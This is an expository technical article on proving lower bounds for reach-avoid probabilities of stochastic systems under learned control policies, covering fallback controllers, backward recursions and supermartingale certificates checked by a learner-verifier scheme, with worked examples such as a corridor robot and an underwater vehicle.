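# Probabilistic reachability guarantees for learned control policies with fallback and switching

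## Stochastic systems, learned policies and fallback controllers

A probabilistic reachability guarantee is a proven lower bound on the probability that a controlled system reaches a desired state. Usually the system must also avoid some danger on the way. For example, a drone must land on its pad without first hitting a mast. Control engineers have long proved such bounds for simple controllers, but many of the best-performing controllers are now neural networks trained by trial and error, and these have usually been tested but not proven to meet a bound. One remedy is to keep a simpler controller, with its own guarantee, ready to take over. Whether the guarantee still holds under this arrangement is a mathematical question that depends on easily overlooked details.

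### The system and the policy

Time runs in whole steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the system has a state xₜ, a list of numbers that captures everything about the present that bears on the future. A controller chooses an action uₜ, a random disturbance wₜ strikes, and together with the old state they fix the new one:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

The function f is the system's dynamics. For a small submarine, the state would be its position, heading and velocities, the action would be the thrust, and the disturbance might be a surge of current. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses this model and draws every disturbance from one specified probability distribution. It also requires f to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its inputs alters the next state by at most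 a fixed multiple of that change. Methods that check a condition at finitely many points need a bound like this to cover the points in between.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, uₜ = π(xₜ). It is stationary if the choice does not depend on the time or the past. Fixing the policy gives a closed-loop system, in which only chance affects what happens from a given starting state. Every event along the way, such as the submarine surfacing within 500 steps, then has a definite probability, even if nobody can compute it.

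In a toy example, a boat lies a whole number of metres from a dock, and its policy is to row one metre towards the dock at every step. At each step, a gust also pushes the boat back two metres with probability 0.4, so the distance grows by one metre with probability 0.4 and shrinks by one metre with probability 0.6. The dock, at distance 0, is the goal set, the states the system should reach. Rocks ten metres from the dock form the failure set, the states it must never enter. A guarantee bounds the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance of entering the goal set before the failure set.

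### What training optimises

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by letting it act, in a simulator or on the real machine, and scoring each step with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total,

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the starting state and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The result is a learned policy, usually a neural network and with no proof of its own.

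A common design trains two networks together. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" estimates the total future reward from a state under that policy. Training adjusts the actor's parameters in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the architecture to Konda and Tsitsiklis and describes the simplest way to train the critic, which is to move the old estimate after each step towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate at the new state. Suppose the estimate is 5 at the present state and 6 at the next, the step earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate of 5 should go up a little. The critic can be wrong because its training targets depend partly on its own estimates. Even a perfect critic would give only an average of rewards, which is not enough in general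 to determine how often the system fails.

Two policies for the same task can have the same average reward but different failure rates. Suppose one policy is slow but always reaches the goal, for a total reward of 6. The other takes a short cut: with probability 0.8 it arrives early and earns 10, and with probability 0.2 it crashes and earns −10. Its average reward is also 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, but its failure rate is 20% instead of 0. A designer could raise the penalty for a crash until the slow policy scores higher, but the score would still combine speed and crashes, so the designer could not work out the crash rate from it.

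It gets worse when discounting enters. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give an example with one good state and one ruined state. In the good state a safe action earns nothing and changes nothing. A risky action earns 1 but carries a 1% chance of ruin, which costs 10 per step for ever. With γ = 0.9, ruin is worth −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, so the value V of always taking the risk satisfies

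V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99V − 0.01 × 100),

which gives V ≈ 0.917. Never taking the risk is worth 0. The reward-maximising policy therefore gambles at every step. Its chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, within 100 steps, and it tends to certainty as the steps go on. The policy with value 0 never fails at all. Discounting is what hides this, since a disaster 100 steps away weighs almost nothing today.

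Similar gaps appear in experiments. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, compared a trained network with a simple controller on the task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright. All rewards are zero or negative, so a total nearer zero is better. The network, taken from late in its training, averaged −341 and ended 77 of 100 trials with the pendulum in the goal set. The simple controller averaged −373 and ended all 100 trials there. The network therefore had the better average reward despite reaching the goal less reliably, but the 95% confidence intervals, ±68 and ±53, overlap widely, so reward alone does not clearly distinguish the two.

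The one exception is when γ = 1 and the only reward is a single 1 for reaching the target. The expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching the target, a standard fact that *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states as a proposition. If the run also ends with no reward at the first failure, the expected total reward equals the reach-avoid probability. Designers seldom train on such a reward alone, partly because they also care about speed and fuel. A network trained on it would still only estimate the probability.

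Another approach is to train the policy to be cautious. Distributional reinforcement learning, covered in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the mean, so training can penalise a wide spread. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated spacecraft-inspection task, a penalty on variance cut the rate of lost missions from 12.9% to 7.5% but also reduced the expected value by about a quarter. The lower loss rate is a real improvement for an operator, but it is a frequency over 12,000 simulated runs and does not bound the probability of loss from the next starting state. Chatterjee and colleagues write that most safety-aware learning methods optimise expected reward and pursue a high probability of safety only empirically.

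### Why keep a fallback, and why not simply use it

A fallback controller is a usually simpler policy with a stated guarantee, to which control can pass. Malaniya and colleagues offer a concrete case in their simulated underwater vehicle. It starts near the bottom of a body of water and has to leave through an opening in the surface 0.8 units wide. Their fallback is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, one of the oldest designs in engineering. It pushes towards the target in proportion to the remaining distance and brakes in proportion to the speed. With x the sideways offset from the opening and vₓ the sideways velocity, the horizontal force it asks for is

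−1.5x − 0.8vₓ.

The vertical force has the same form, plus a term that cancels the vehicle's weight. The controller converts both forces into commands for the two thrusters and clips those commands to the thrusters' limits.

The PD controller takes the vehicle roughly straight to the opening. The direct route crosses a contaminated zone, where each step reduces the reward by 5 points, and the vehicle drives through it because the PD formula has no term for the zone. Its average return over 100 trials was −660, while a well-trained network averaged −539. Both reached the opening every time, so the advantage of the learned policy over the certified controller is its higher return.

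The network also succeeded in 100 of 100 trials, but that is not enough to trust it, because trials are the only evidence that it works. A copy saved midway through training reached the opening in 1 of 100 trials, with an average return of −2,983, and nothing in the form of the two networks distinguishes them. Even 100 successes in 100 independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 97%.

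That last point applies to the PD controller as well. Malaniya and colleagues assume that it reaches the goal and support the assumption with the same kind of trial record. Their simulation of the vehicle has no disturbances after the random start, and the thrusters saturate, so the textbook stability proof for PD control does not carry over by itself. The controller illustrates a fallback well, but it is a weak example of a certified one. It would also fail if the contaminated zone were declared a failure set, because the route it takes to the opening in every trial passes through that zone.

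The idea of backing up a complex component with a simple one is older than deep learning. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a slow sorting program that engineers have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program with a time limit, under a guard that lets it reorder the items but not alter them, and then check whether its output is in order. If the output fails the check or comes late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which flies on sophisticated control software written for it and carries a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

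Combining policies is difficult mostly because the fallback has to start from whatever state the previous policy left. Sorting avoids this problem, since a bad sort only wastes a little time and the slow program can start again from the same list. A vehicle that has followed a bad command has a different position and speed, and the fallback may no longer be able to save it.

### Four ideas from probability

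The proofs rest on four notions, and the boat is enough to illustrate them.

*Conditional expectation* is the average of an uncertain quantity given the observations so far. If the boat is now 5 metres from the dock, the conditional expectation of its next distance is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 metres.

A process has the *Markov property* when its future depends on the past only through the present state. When the boat is at 5 metres, the probabilities of its future positions are the same whether it drifted in from 6 or was blown out from 4. A stationary policy with independent disturbances always produces a Markov process. Under a rule that depends on past events, such as "hand over after the third gust", the distance alone is no longer Markov, but the property holds again if the state also includes the number of gusts so far.

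A *stopping time* is a random moment that an observer can recognise when it comes, without seeing the future. The first time the boat is 7 metres out is a stopping time, but the last time is not, because nobody on board can know that the boat will never be there again. *Martingales in discrete time*, a set of lecture notes, uses the same contrast between first entry and last visit. The distinction matters for a handover, the moment at which control passes from one policy to another. A machine can follow the rule "switch when the boat reaches 7 metres", but generally not "switch one step before it would have struck the rocks". At a stopping time, the Markov property also lets us forget the history and treat the system as if it were starting fresh from its present state. That would be a mistake at a last visit, since a boat starting fresh from 7 metres may well come back there.

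A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. The boat's distance is a supermartingale, provided that the boat stays put once it has docked or struck. From 5 metres, for example, the expected next distance is 4.8, although the distance may still increase on individual steps. A supermartingale that cannot go below zero rarely climbs far above its starting value, which makes supermartingales useful for proofs about failure.

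Whether a given quantity is a supermartingale depends on the policy. If the crew stops rowing, the boat holds its place in calm air and a gust still pushes it back two metres. From 5 metres, the expected next distance is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 metres, so the distance rises on average from a state where it would fall on average if the crew rowed.

This raises three questions. First, what probability does the guarantee bound, in terms of the starting states, the number of steps and what counts as failure? Second, how can we prove a lower bound on that probability when we cannot list all the trajectories of a neural network acting under noise? Third, if a proof relies on some quantity decreasing on average while the fallback is active, what bound still holds after the learned policy has run for a while and control returns to the fallback?

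## The probability of reaching the goal before failure

Whether a vehicle reaches its goal with probability 0.95 depends on where it starts, how much time it has, and how runs in which it neither arrives nor crashes are counted. The definition of the reach-avoid probability specifies all three.

Write G for the goal set and F for the failure set, which share no states. Start the system at a state x, run it under a fixed policy, and let τ_G be the first step at which the state lies in G, with τ_G = ∞ if that never happens. Define τ_F in the same way for F. The reach-avoid probability over a horizon of n steps is

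pₙ(x) = P(τ_G ≤ n and τ_G < τ_F),

and over an infinite horizon it is

p(x) = P(τ_G < ∞ and τ_G < τ_F).

A run that has neither reached the goal nor failed when the horizon ends counts as unsuccessful, just as a crash does. A longer horizon can only add successful runs, so pₙ(x) never decreases as n grows. Its limit is p(x), because any run that reaches the goal does so after finitely many steps. A proof that the vehicle succeeds within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95 therefore gives the same lower bound for the infinite horizon. An infinite-horizon guarantee doesn't imply a 100-step one, since a policy with p(x) = 1 may need a million steps.

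*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) applies the infinite-horizon definition to neural-network policies. It requires the bound to hold from every starting state in a given set, which is stronger than a bound on the average over random starting states.

### The backward recursion

The way to compute pₙ is to look one step ahead. If x is in the goal set, the probability is 1, and if x is in the failure set, it is 0. Otherwise the system moves to a random new state x′ with n − 1 steps left. By the Markov property, the chance of success from there is pₙ₋₁(x′), however the system arrived. Averaging over x′ gives

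pₙ(x) = 1 if x is in G,
pₙ(x) = 0 if x is in F,
pₙ(x) = E[pₙ₋₁(x′)] otherwise.

The calculation is a backward recursion. It starts at the end of the horizon, when no steps remain, with p₀ equal to 1 on the goal set and 0 everywhere else, and works back towards the start. It requires knowing the probabilities of the next state.

Take a robot in a corridor with positions 0 to 5. The goal is at 0, failure is at 5, and the robot starts at 2. At each step it moves one position towards the goal with probability 0.8 and slips one position away with probability 0.2. The recursion gives these probabilities of success:

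| Steps allowed | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.845 | 0.512 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.907 | 0.725 |
| No limit | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.751 |

Each entry is calculated from the row for one step fewer. For example, from position 2 with four steps allowed, the robot moves to position 3 or 1 with three steps left, so the entry is 0.8 × 0.928 + 0.2 × 0.512 ≈ 0.845. The robot fails within those four steps with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, by slipping three times in a row. The remaining 0.147 is the probability that it has neither reached the goal nor failed after four steps.

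The last row needs a different method, since nobody can apply the recursion infinitely often. In the limit the probabilities satisfy

p(x) = 0.8 p(x − 1) + 0.2 p(x + 1)

at positions 1 to 4, which rearranges to

p(x) − p(x + 1) = 4 [p(x − 1) − p(x)].

So each step away from the goal lowers p four times as much as the step before it. If the drop from position 0 to position 1 is d, the later drops are 4d, 16d, 64d and 256d. The five drops add up to 341d, and p falls from 1 at the goal to 0 at the failure position, so 341d = 1. The first two drops add up to 5d, so p(2) = 1 − 5/341 = 1 − 15/1023, or about 0.985.

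The starting set matters a good deal even in this small example. A guarantee of 0.93 holds for starts at 1, 2 and 3 but not at 4. If a tester places the robot at one of the four positions at random, it succeeds in about 92% of trials, but this average does not show that it succeeds only 75% of the time from position 4.

### Where the recursion comes from

Control theorists first developed this approach for safety. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) studied the probability that a system stays inside a safe set for N steps. A hybrid system's state combines continuous quantities, such as temperatures, with a discrete mode, such as which heater is on. They assigned each step a factor of 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not. The product of these factors is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0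 otherwise, so its expected value is the safety probability. Evaluating the product backwards from its last factor gives a recursion in which the value is 0 outside the safe set and the expected value at the next step inside it.

The case study has two rooms, each with its own heater, and at most one heater can be on at a time. The aim is to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes. A command to change which heater is on works only with probability 0.8. The recursion produced the best switching policy and a map of the starting temperatures from which that policy meets the aim with probability at least 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 0.97.

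That problem has no goal to reach. Summers and Lygeros added one in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010). For each possible arrival time k up to the horizon, they form a product that equals 1 if the state is safe and outside the goal at every step before k and inside the goal at step k, and 0 otherwise. They then add these products. A run can have only one first arrival, so the sum is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is pₙ. They also treat a variant in which the system must be in the goal set at the final step, which is a different requirement if the system can reach the goal early and then leave.

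### Why the infinite-horizon equation can mislead

Without a time limit, the recursion becomes an equation with the same function on both sides, where p is 1 on G, 0 on F, and E[p(x′)] elsewhere. The true reach-avoid probability solves this equation, but other functions may too.

Suppose a robot at S reaches its goal on the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams in a state J that leads only back to J. The equation at J is p(J) = p(J), which holds for any number. If p(J) = c, the equation at S gives p(S) = 0.5 + 0.5c. Setting c = 1 gives p(S) = 1, even though the robot jams half the time. The correct value is c = 0, since a jammed robot never reaches the goal, and then p(S) = 0.5. Negative values of c also solve the equations and make p(S) too low, but a probability cannot be negative, so the correct solution is the smallest non-negative one.

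This holds in general, and the proof is short. Let W be any non-negative solution. Then p₀ ≤ W everywhere, because p₀ and W are both 1 on the goal set and p₀ is 0 elsewhere. If pₙ ≤ W everywhere, then outside G and F

pₙ₊₁(x) = E[pₙ(x′)] ≤ E[W(x′)] = W(x),

so the inequality survives one more step. By induction it holds for every n, and therefore for the limit p. The true value p is itself a solution, so it is the smallest non-negative one.

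This result shows only that the success probability is at most W(x) when W solves the equation. A guarantee requires a lower bound, and proving one means ruling out, or at least limiting, runs that continue forever without reaching the goal or failing.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, work out when the ambiguity disappears. They assume that the next-state probabilities vary continuously with the state and that the undecided region, outside both G and F, is closed and bounded. The solution is then unique exactly when that region contains no absorbing set, meaning a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. In that case a long finite horizon also approximates the infinite one. Let m be the smallest number of steps for which the chance of remaining undecided is below some ρ < 1 or equal to it,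 whatever the starting state, with ρ the worst such chance. Then

p(x) − pₙ(x) ≤ m ρ^⌊n/m⌋ / (1 − ρ),

where ⌊n/m⌋ is n/m rounded down.

In the corridor, m is 2 and ρ is 0.96, because a robot at position 3 can finish within two steps only by slipping twice, which has probability 0.04. The bound is valid but loose. It guarantees an error below 0.01 from every start only after 418 steps, while the actual error from position 2 is about 0.004 after 12 steps.

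A second recursion from above gives a tighter check, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains for systems with finitely many states. It starts with 1 everywhere except on the failure set, so it gives the probability of not having failed yet. After ten steps from position 2, the lower recursion gives 0.975 and the upper one 0.986; the true value is 0.985. For the jamming robot, the upper value at J stays at 1 and the bounds at S stay at 0.5 and 1, so the gap never closes. The fix for a finite model is to find traps like J and set their value to 0 before the calculation starts.

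### The best achievable probability

So far the policy has been fixed. If a designer may choose the action, the natural benchmark is the largest reach-avoid probability that any policy achieves from x. Its recursion takes the best action at each undecided state:

pₙ*(x) = max over actions a of E[pₙ₋₁*(x′)].

With a finite horizon, the best action may depend on the time left. Suppose the corridor robot can also leap from position 2, landing on the goal with probability 0.3 and in the failure set with probability 0.7. It should leap if only one step is left, since an ordinary step cannot reach the goal in time, but it should walk if there is no time limit, since walking then succeeds with probability 0.985. In the heating study, the best commands hardly changed over the 60 steps except near the end.

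*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) shows that with an infinite horizon a stationary policy can achieve the maximum probability of reaching the goal before failure, and that this maximum is again the smallest non-negative solution of the equation it satisfies. The paper assumes some continuity and, more importantly, that every run under every policy considered ends in the goal or in failure.

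That assumption matters, for example, if the corridor robot also has a "wait" action that leaves it where it is. At position 2, waiting and walking both keep the best achievable probability at 0.985, so the equation rates them equally, but a robot that always waits never arrives. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros call a policy "thrifty" if it takes only actions that preserve the best achievable probability, and "equalizing" if the expected value remaining in undecided runs goes to zero in the long run. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both, so always waiting, which is thrifty but not equalizing, is not optimal.

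When waiting is possible, the equation also has a wrong solution, the function that equals 1 everywhere outside the failure set. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) gives the absence of end components as the condition that rules this out in a finite model. End components are sets of states in which suitable actions can keep the system forever. If a model has them, one can collapse each into a single state, or into the losing state if it has no exit, without changing the true values.

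Stationary policies lose their advantage once the designer separately caps the probability of ever failing. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, using a three-state example with a start, a goal and a failure state. At the start, the system can wait or try for the goal. Each try reaches the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β), fails with probability 0.1β, and otherwise leaves the system at the start. A stationary policy that tries with any nonzero probability eventually reaches the goal or fails, and its probability of failing is β.

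Now set β = 0.1 and cap the failure probability at 0.09. Any stationary policy that ever tries exceeds the cap, so the only permitted stationary policy waits forever and reaches the goal with probability 0. A policy with one bit of memory can choose at random at the start, trying persistently with probability 0.9 and waiting forever with probability 0.1. It fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which the cap allows, and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the cap at β(1 − β), the gap between the two success probabilities approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

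The mathematical result holds even if some operators or regulators find it odd to meet a safety limit by randomly deciding whether to attempt the mission. The gain also appears in a less artificial six-state example with a cap of 0.15, where Omidi and colleagues' method switches once, at a random time, between two stationary policies. It reaches the goal with probability 0.537, compared with 0.383 for the stationary policy that the standard construction derives from the same solution.

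None of these maxima guarantees how well a learned policy will perform. The best policy may succeed with probability 0.99 while a trained network succeeds with probability 0.4. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in reinforcement learning for tasks written in formal logic, where results about the optimal policy may exist but do not carry over to the policy that training produces.

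### Other objectives with similar names

Engineers use several related notions, sometimes loosely. The following runs, all starting at position 2, show how five of them differ. In these runs, the robot can leave the failure set after entering it, as it could leave a contaminated patch. In the last run, the robot can take steps of any size.

| Run | Reach-avoid | Safety | Reaching | Reaching and staying | Convergence |
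|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Crosses the failure set, then parks at the goal | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Touches the goal, then drives into the failure set and stays there | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Halves its distance to the goal at every step | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Safety means never entering the failure set, so its probability is 1 minus the probability of ever entering that set. Reaching the goal with no safety requirement is the special case of reach-avoid with an empty failure set.

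The third run surprises people most because the reach-avoid event is complete at the first visit to the goal, whatever happens afterwards. Žikelić and colleagues introduce their constraint as one under which the system "converges to the target region", but their formal definition requires only a single visit. Omidi and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system can never leave the goal set or the failure set after entering it. This assumption is reasonable for a boat that has docked or been wrecked, but less so for a drone that has to hover over a point.

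If the system must also stay at the goal, a designer has to prove that separately. Abate, Prandini and colleagues suggest two stages, first steering the state into a small region within a finite horizon, then treating remaining there as an infinite-horizon safety problem. Under noise, the second stage is sensitive to modelling errors, because an arbitrarily small change in the one-step probabilities can reduce the probability of staying for ever from 1 to 0, as Tkachev and Abate prove. For example, a model may have a docking latch that never opens, while the real latch slips with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step. The real probability of staying docked for 1,000 steps is still about 0.99, but the probability of staying docked for ever is 0.

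Convergence concerns the distance to the goal as time goes to infinity. A robot that halves its distance to the point 0 at every step gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. If the goal is enlarged to include everything within a centimetre of 0, the same robot reaches it after a few steps.

A point is stable if, for any tolerance around it, every run that starts close enough to the point stays within the tolerance. A robot that always stands still makes every point stable, since a start one centimetre away stays one centimetre away, but it neither reaches the goal nor converges to it. Runs can also converge to a goal that is unstable. Suppose the goal on a circular track of length 1 is the point where positions 0 and 1 meet, and the policy moves the robot from x to √x. From 0.0001 the robot goes to 0.01, then 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, and it approaches the goal from the other side.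 Every run converges, but the goal is unstable because a robot that starts just past it travels almost the whole way round first. The run is safe if the far side of the track is free of hazards, but it may enter the failure set if that set lies there.

### How far expected return can stand in for it

Expected return agrees with the reach-avoid probability only when the designer chooses the reward carefully. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros examine what happens when the reward changes slightly. If the reward is 1 for arriving, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, a policy that certainly arrives after 20 steps scores 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A policy that arrives after 2 steps with probability 0.5, and otherwise crashes, scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41.

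Adding a constant to the reward can be worse. If a robot receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing and 0 for every other step, with no discounting, its expected total reward is the probability of success minus the probability of failure. When every run ends in success or failure, the best policy for this reward also maximises the reach-avoid probability. Adding 1 to all three rewards gives the robot 1 for each step before the run ends, so the best policy now avoids both the goal and the failure set for as long as possible.

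A discounted value can give a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability p(x). Abate, Contro and colleagues express the value through τ_G, the time at which the system first enters the rewarded set. If the reward is 1 per step in the goal set and the system never leaves the goal or failure set after entering it, the value times 1 − γ equals the average of γ^τ_G over all runs, counting runs that never reach the goal as 0. That average cannot exceed p(x). In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the bound from position 2 is 0.72, well below the true probability of 0.985. A critic's estimate of the value may be too high, so it does not guarantee a lower bound. Omidi and colleagues remove the gap between the value and p(x) by using the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. Each run then averages exactly 1 if it ends in the goal set and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals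 p(x).

### Why a grid does not scale

The corridor has six states, so a small table can hold all the probabilities. A vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list every state. The usual workaround is to divide the state space into cells and run the recursion as if each cell were one state. Tkachev and Abate cite results that bound the resulting error by λn, where n is the horizon and λ depends on how fine the cells are.

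Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical as variables are added, because the number of cells grows exponentially. With 100 divisions per variable, a model of the temperatures in two rooms needs 10,000 cells for each heater mode. A vehicle that moves in a vertical plane has six variables (two coordinates, a tilt angle and their three rates of change) and needs 10¹² cells. At 8 bytes per cell, the table of values takes 8 terabytes, not counting the probabilities of moving from one cell to another. A drone in three dimensions has twelve variables and needs 10²⁴ cells.

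Longer horizons require finer grids for the same accuracy, because errors accumulate over the steps. If λ is proportional to cell width, doubling the horizon means halving the cell width in every dimension, which multiplies the number of cells by 64 for the vehicle and by 4,096 for the drone. Using finer cells only where the value changes quickly would save a lot of memory, but in general the number of cells would still grow exponentially with dimension. Over an infinite horizon, the bound λn is useless by itself, however fine the grid.

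A grid method computes p at every state to a chosen accuracy, which is more than a guarantee requires. To show that a vehicle succeeds with probability at least 0.95, we only need to find one function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities.

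## Supermartingale certificates for a learned policy

A single function of the state, which Žikelić and colleagues call a reach-avoid supermartingale, can prove a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. It works like a danger level that is low where the system starts, high in the failure set, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the goal. The level therefore seldom climbs as high as it is in the failure set. It also can't keep falling forever, because it is never negative, so the system can't wander indefinitely.

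### The four conditions

Fix the dynamics, a stationary policy π and the probability p < 1 that we want to prove, and let M = 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, M is 20. A continuous function V of the state is a reach-avoid supermartingale if

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
3. V(x) ≥ M at every state in the failure set;
4. for some fixed ε > 0, E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the goal set with V(x) ≤ M, where x′ is the next state under π.

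To get from a start to the failure set, V has to grow at least M-fold against its own tendency to fall.

Condition 4 does not apply inside the goal set, where the run has already succeeded, or at states where V exceeds M. The second exemption lets a designer exclude states from which the policy does badly, but every visit to them then counts as a failure. The robot from the previous section jams with probability 0.5 and never leaves the jammed state J. V therefore cannot decrease at J, so a certificate must give J a value above M. At the preceding state S, half of that value is included in the expected next value of V, so 0.5M < 1 and therefore p < 0.5. The false solution p(S) = 1 satisfies the infinite-horizon equation, but no reach-avoid supermartingale can prove it.

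The conditions combine two older certificates. If there is no goal set and ε = 0, V is a stochastic barrier function, which bounds the probability of ever failing. If there is no failure set and the expected decrease is required everywhere outside the goal, V is a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. For systems without noise, the classical certificate is a Lyapunov function, which decreases at every step, so the state cannot leave a region where the function is below a given level. With noise, V decreases only on average, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The method cannot prove p = 1 when there is a failure set, because M would be infinite.

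### Why the conditions prove the bound

Start the system at x₀ and let T be the first step at which it is in the goal set or V is at least M. Let Yₜ be V(xₜ) up to step T, and freeze it at V(x_T) from then on. Condition 4 applies at every step before T, and nothing changes afterwards, so

E[Yₜ₊₁] ≤ E[Yₜ] − ε P(T > t).

To show that the run ends, add up these inequalities for the first n steps:

0 ≤ E[Yₙ] ≤ V(x₀) − ε [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)].

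As n grows, the sum in brackets tends to the expected value of T. Hence E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε ≤ 1/ε, so T is finite with probability 1.

To bound the failures, note that the same inequalities give E[Yₙ] ≤ V(x₀) ≤ 1. A run that has stopped at a value of M or more by step n contributes at least M to this average, and no run contributes less than 0. Therefore

M × P(T ≤ n and V(x_T) ≥ M) ≤ 1,

and the probability on the left is at most 1/M = 1 − p, whatever n is.

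So a run stops with probability 1, and the probability that it stops with V at M or more is at most 1 − p. Therefore, with probability at least p, the run stops in the goal set with V below M throughout. Such a run never enters the failure set, because V is at least M everywhere in that set.

The first inequality also gives a finite-horizon guarantee. Because E[T] ≤ 1/ε, the probability that a run is still going after n steps is at most 1/(εn). The system therefore reaches the goal safely within n steps with probability at least p − 1/(εn).

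### The corridor

Take the corridor again, where each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, and try V(i) = 3^(i − 2):

| Position | V | Expected next V | Expected decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (goal) | 0.111 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.044 |
| 2 (start) | 1 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 (failure) | 27 | – | – |

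The expected next value at every undecided position is 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3 ≈ 0.867 times the current value. All four conditions hold with M = 27 and ε = 0.044, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/27, or 96.3%. The exact probability is 98.5%.

The bound of 1/27 on the probability of failure would be exact only if failed runs accounted for all of V's starting value of 1. They account for 27 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.40 of it. Successful runs end at position 0, where V is still 1/9, and account for 0.11. The other 0.49 is the total expected decrease in V over a run.

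A steeper function gives a tighter probability bound. With base 3.9 instead of 3, V reaches 59.3 at the failure position, which gives a bound of 98.3%. With base 4, the expected value of V stays constant, so condition 4 fails. But a steeper function also has a smaller ε, which weakens the bound on the time. Base 3 bounds the expected duration by 22.5 steps and base 3.9 by about 260, while the robot takes 3.2 steps on average.

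If we already knew the failure probability q(x) and the expected remaining duration m(x) from every state, we could get as close to the exact value as we liked. The function q(x) + δm(x) falls by exactly δ per step on average, because q does not change on average and m falls by 1. Dividing this function by its value at the start gives a certificate for p = 1 − q(2) − δm(2). With δ = 0.0001 this again gives 98.5%, but the certificate is unnecessary if we already know q.

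### Training a certificate and checking it

V is impractical to find by hand for a neural policy, so Žikelić and colleagues make V a second neural network. A learner trains the policy and V, and a verifier tries to prove that they satisfy the four conditions. The guarantee depends only on the verifier being correct, because a valid proof holds however the learner found the policy and V.

The learner first trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 in the goal set and −1 in the failure set. It then trains V on a penalty that measures how badly V violates the conditions at a collection of states. A starting state where V is 1.3 adds to the penalty, as does a failure state where V is below M. For condition 4, the learner draws a few random disturbances, averages V over the resulting next states, and penalises any average that is not far enough below V(x). The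 last layer of the network outputs only positive numbers, so condition 1 always holds. The learner also trains the policy on the same penalty, so it can lower the expected value of V at the next state by changing the actions as well as V.

A low penalty is still only evidence from samples. To turn it into a proof, the verifier lays a grid over the state space such that every state x lies within a distance τ of some grid point x̃. At the grid points it checks a stricter version of condition 4:

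E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, each a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. We get the formula for K by tracing the effect of a small move from x̃ to x through the control loop. The state changes by at most τ and the action by at most L_π τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ and its V-value by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The current value V(x) can also be lower than V(x̃) by up to L_V τ. If the average decrease at x̃ exceeds the sum of these two bounds, V also decreases on average at x.

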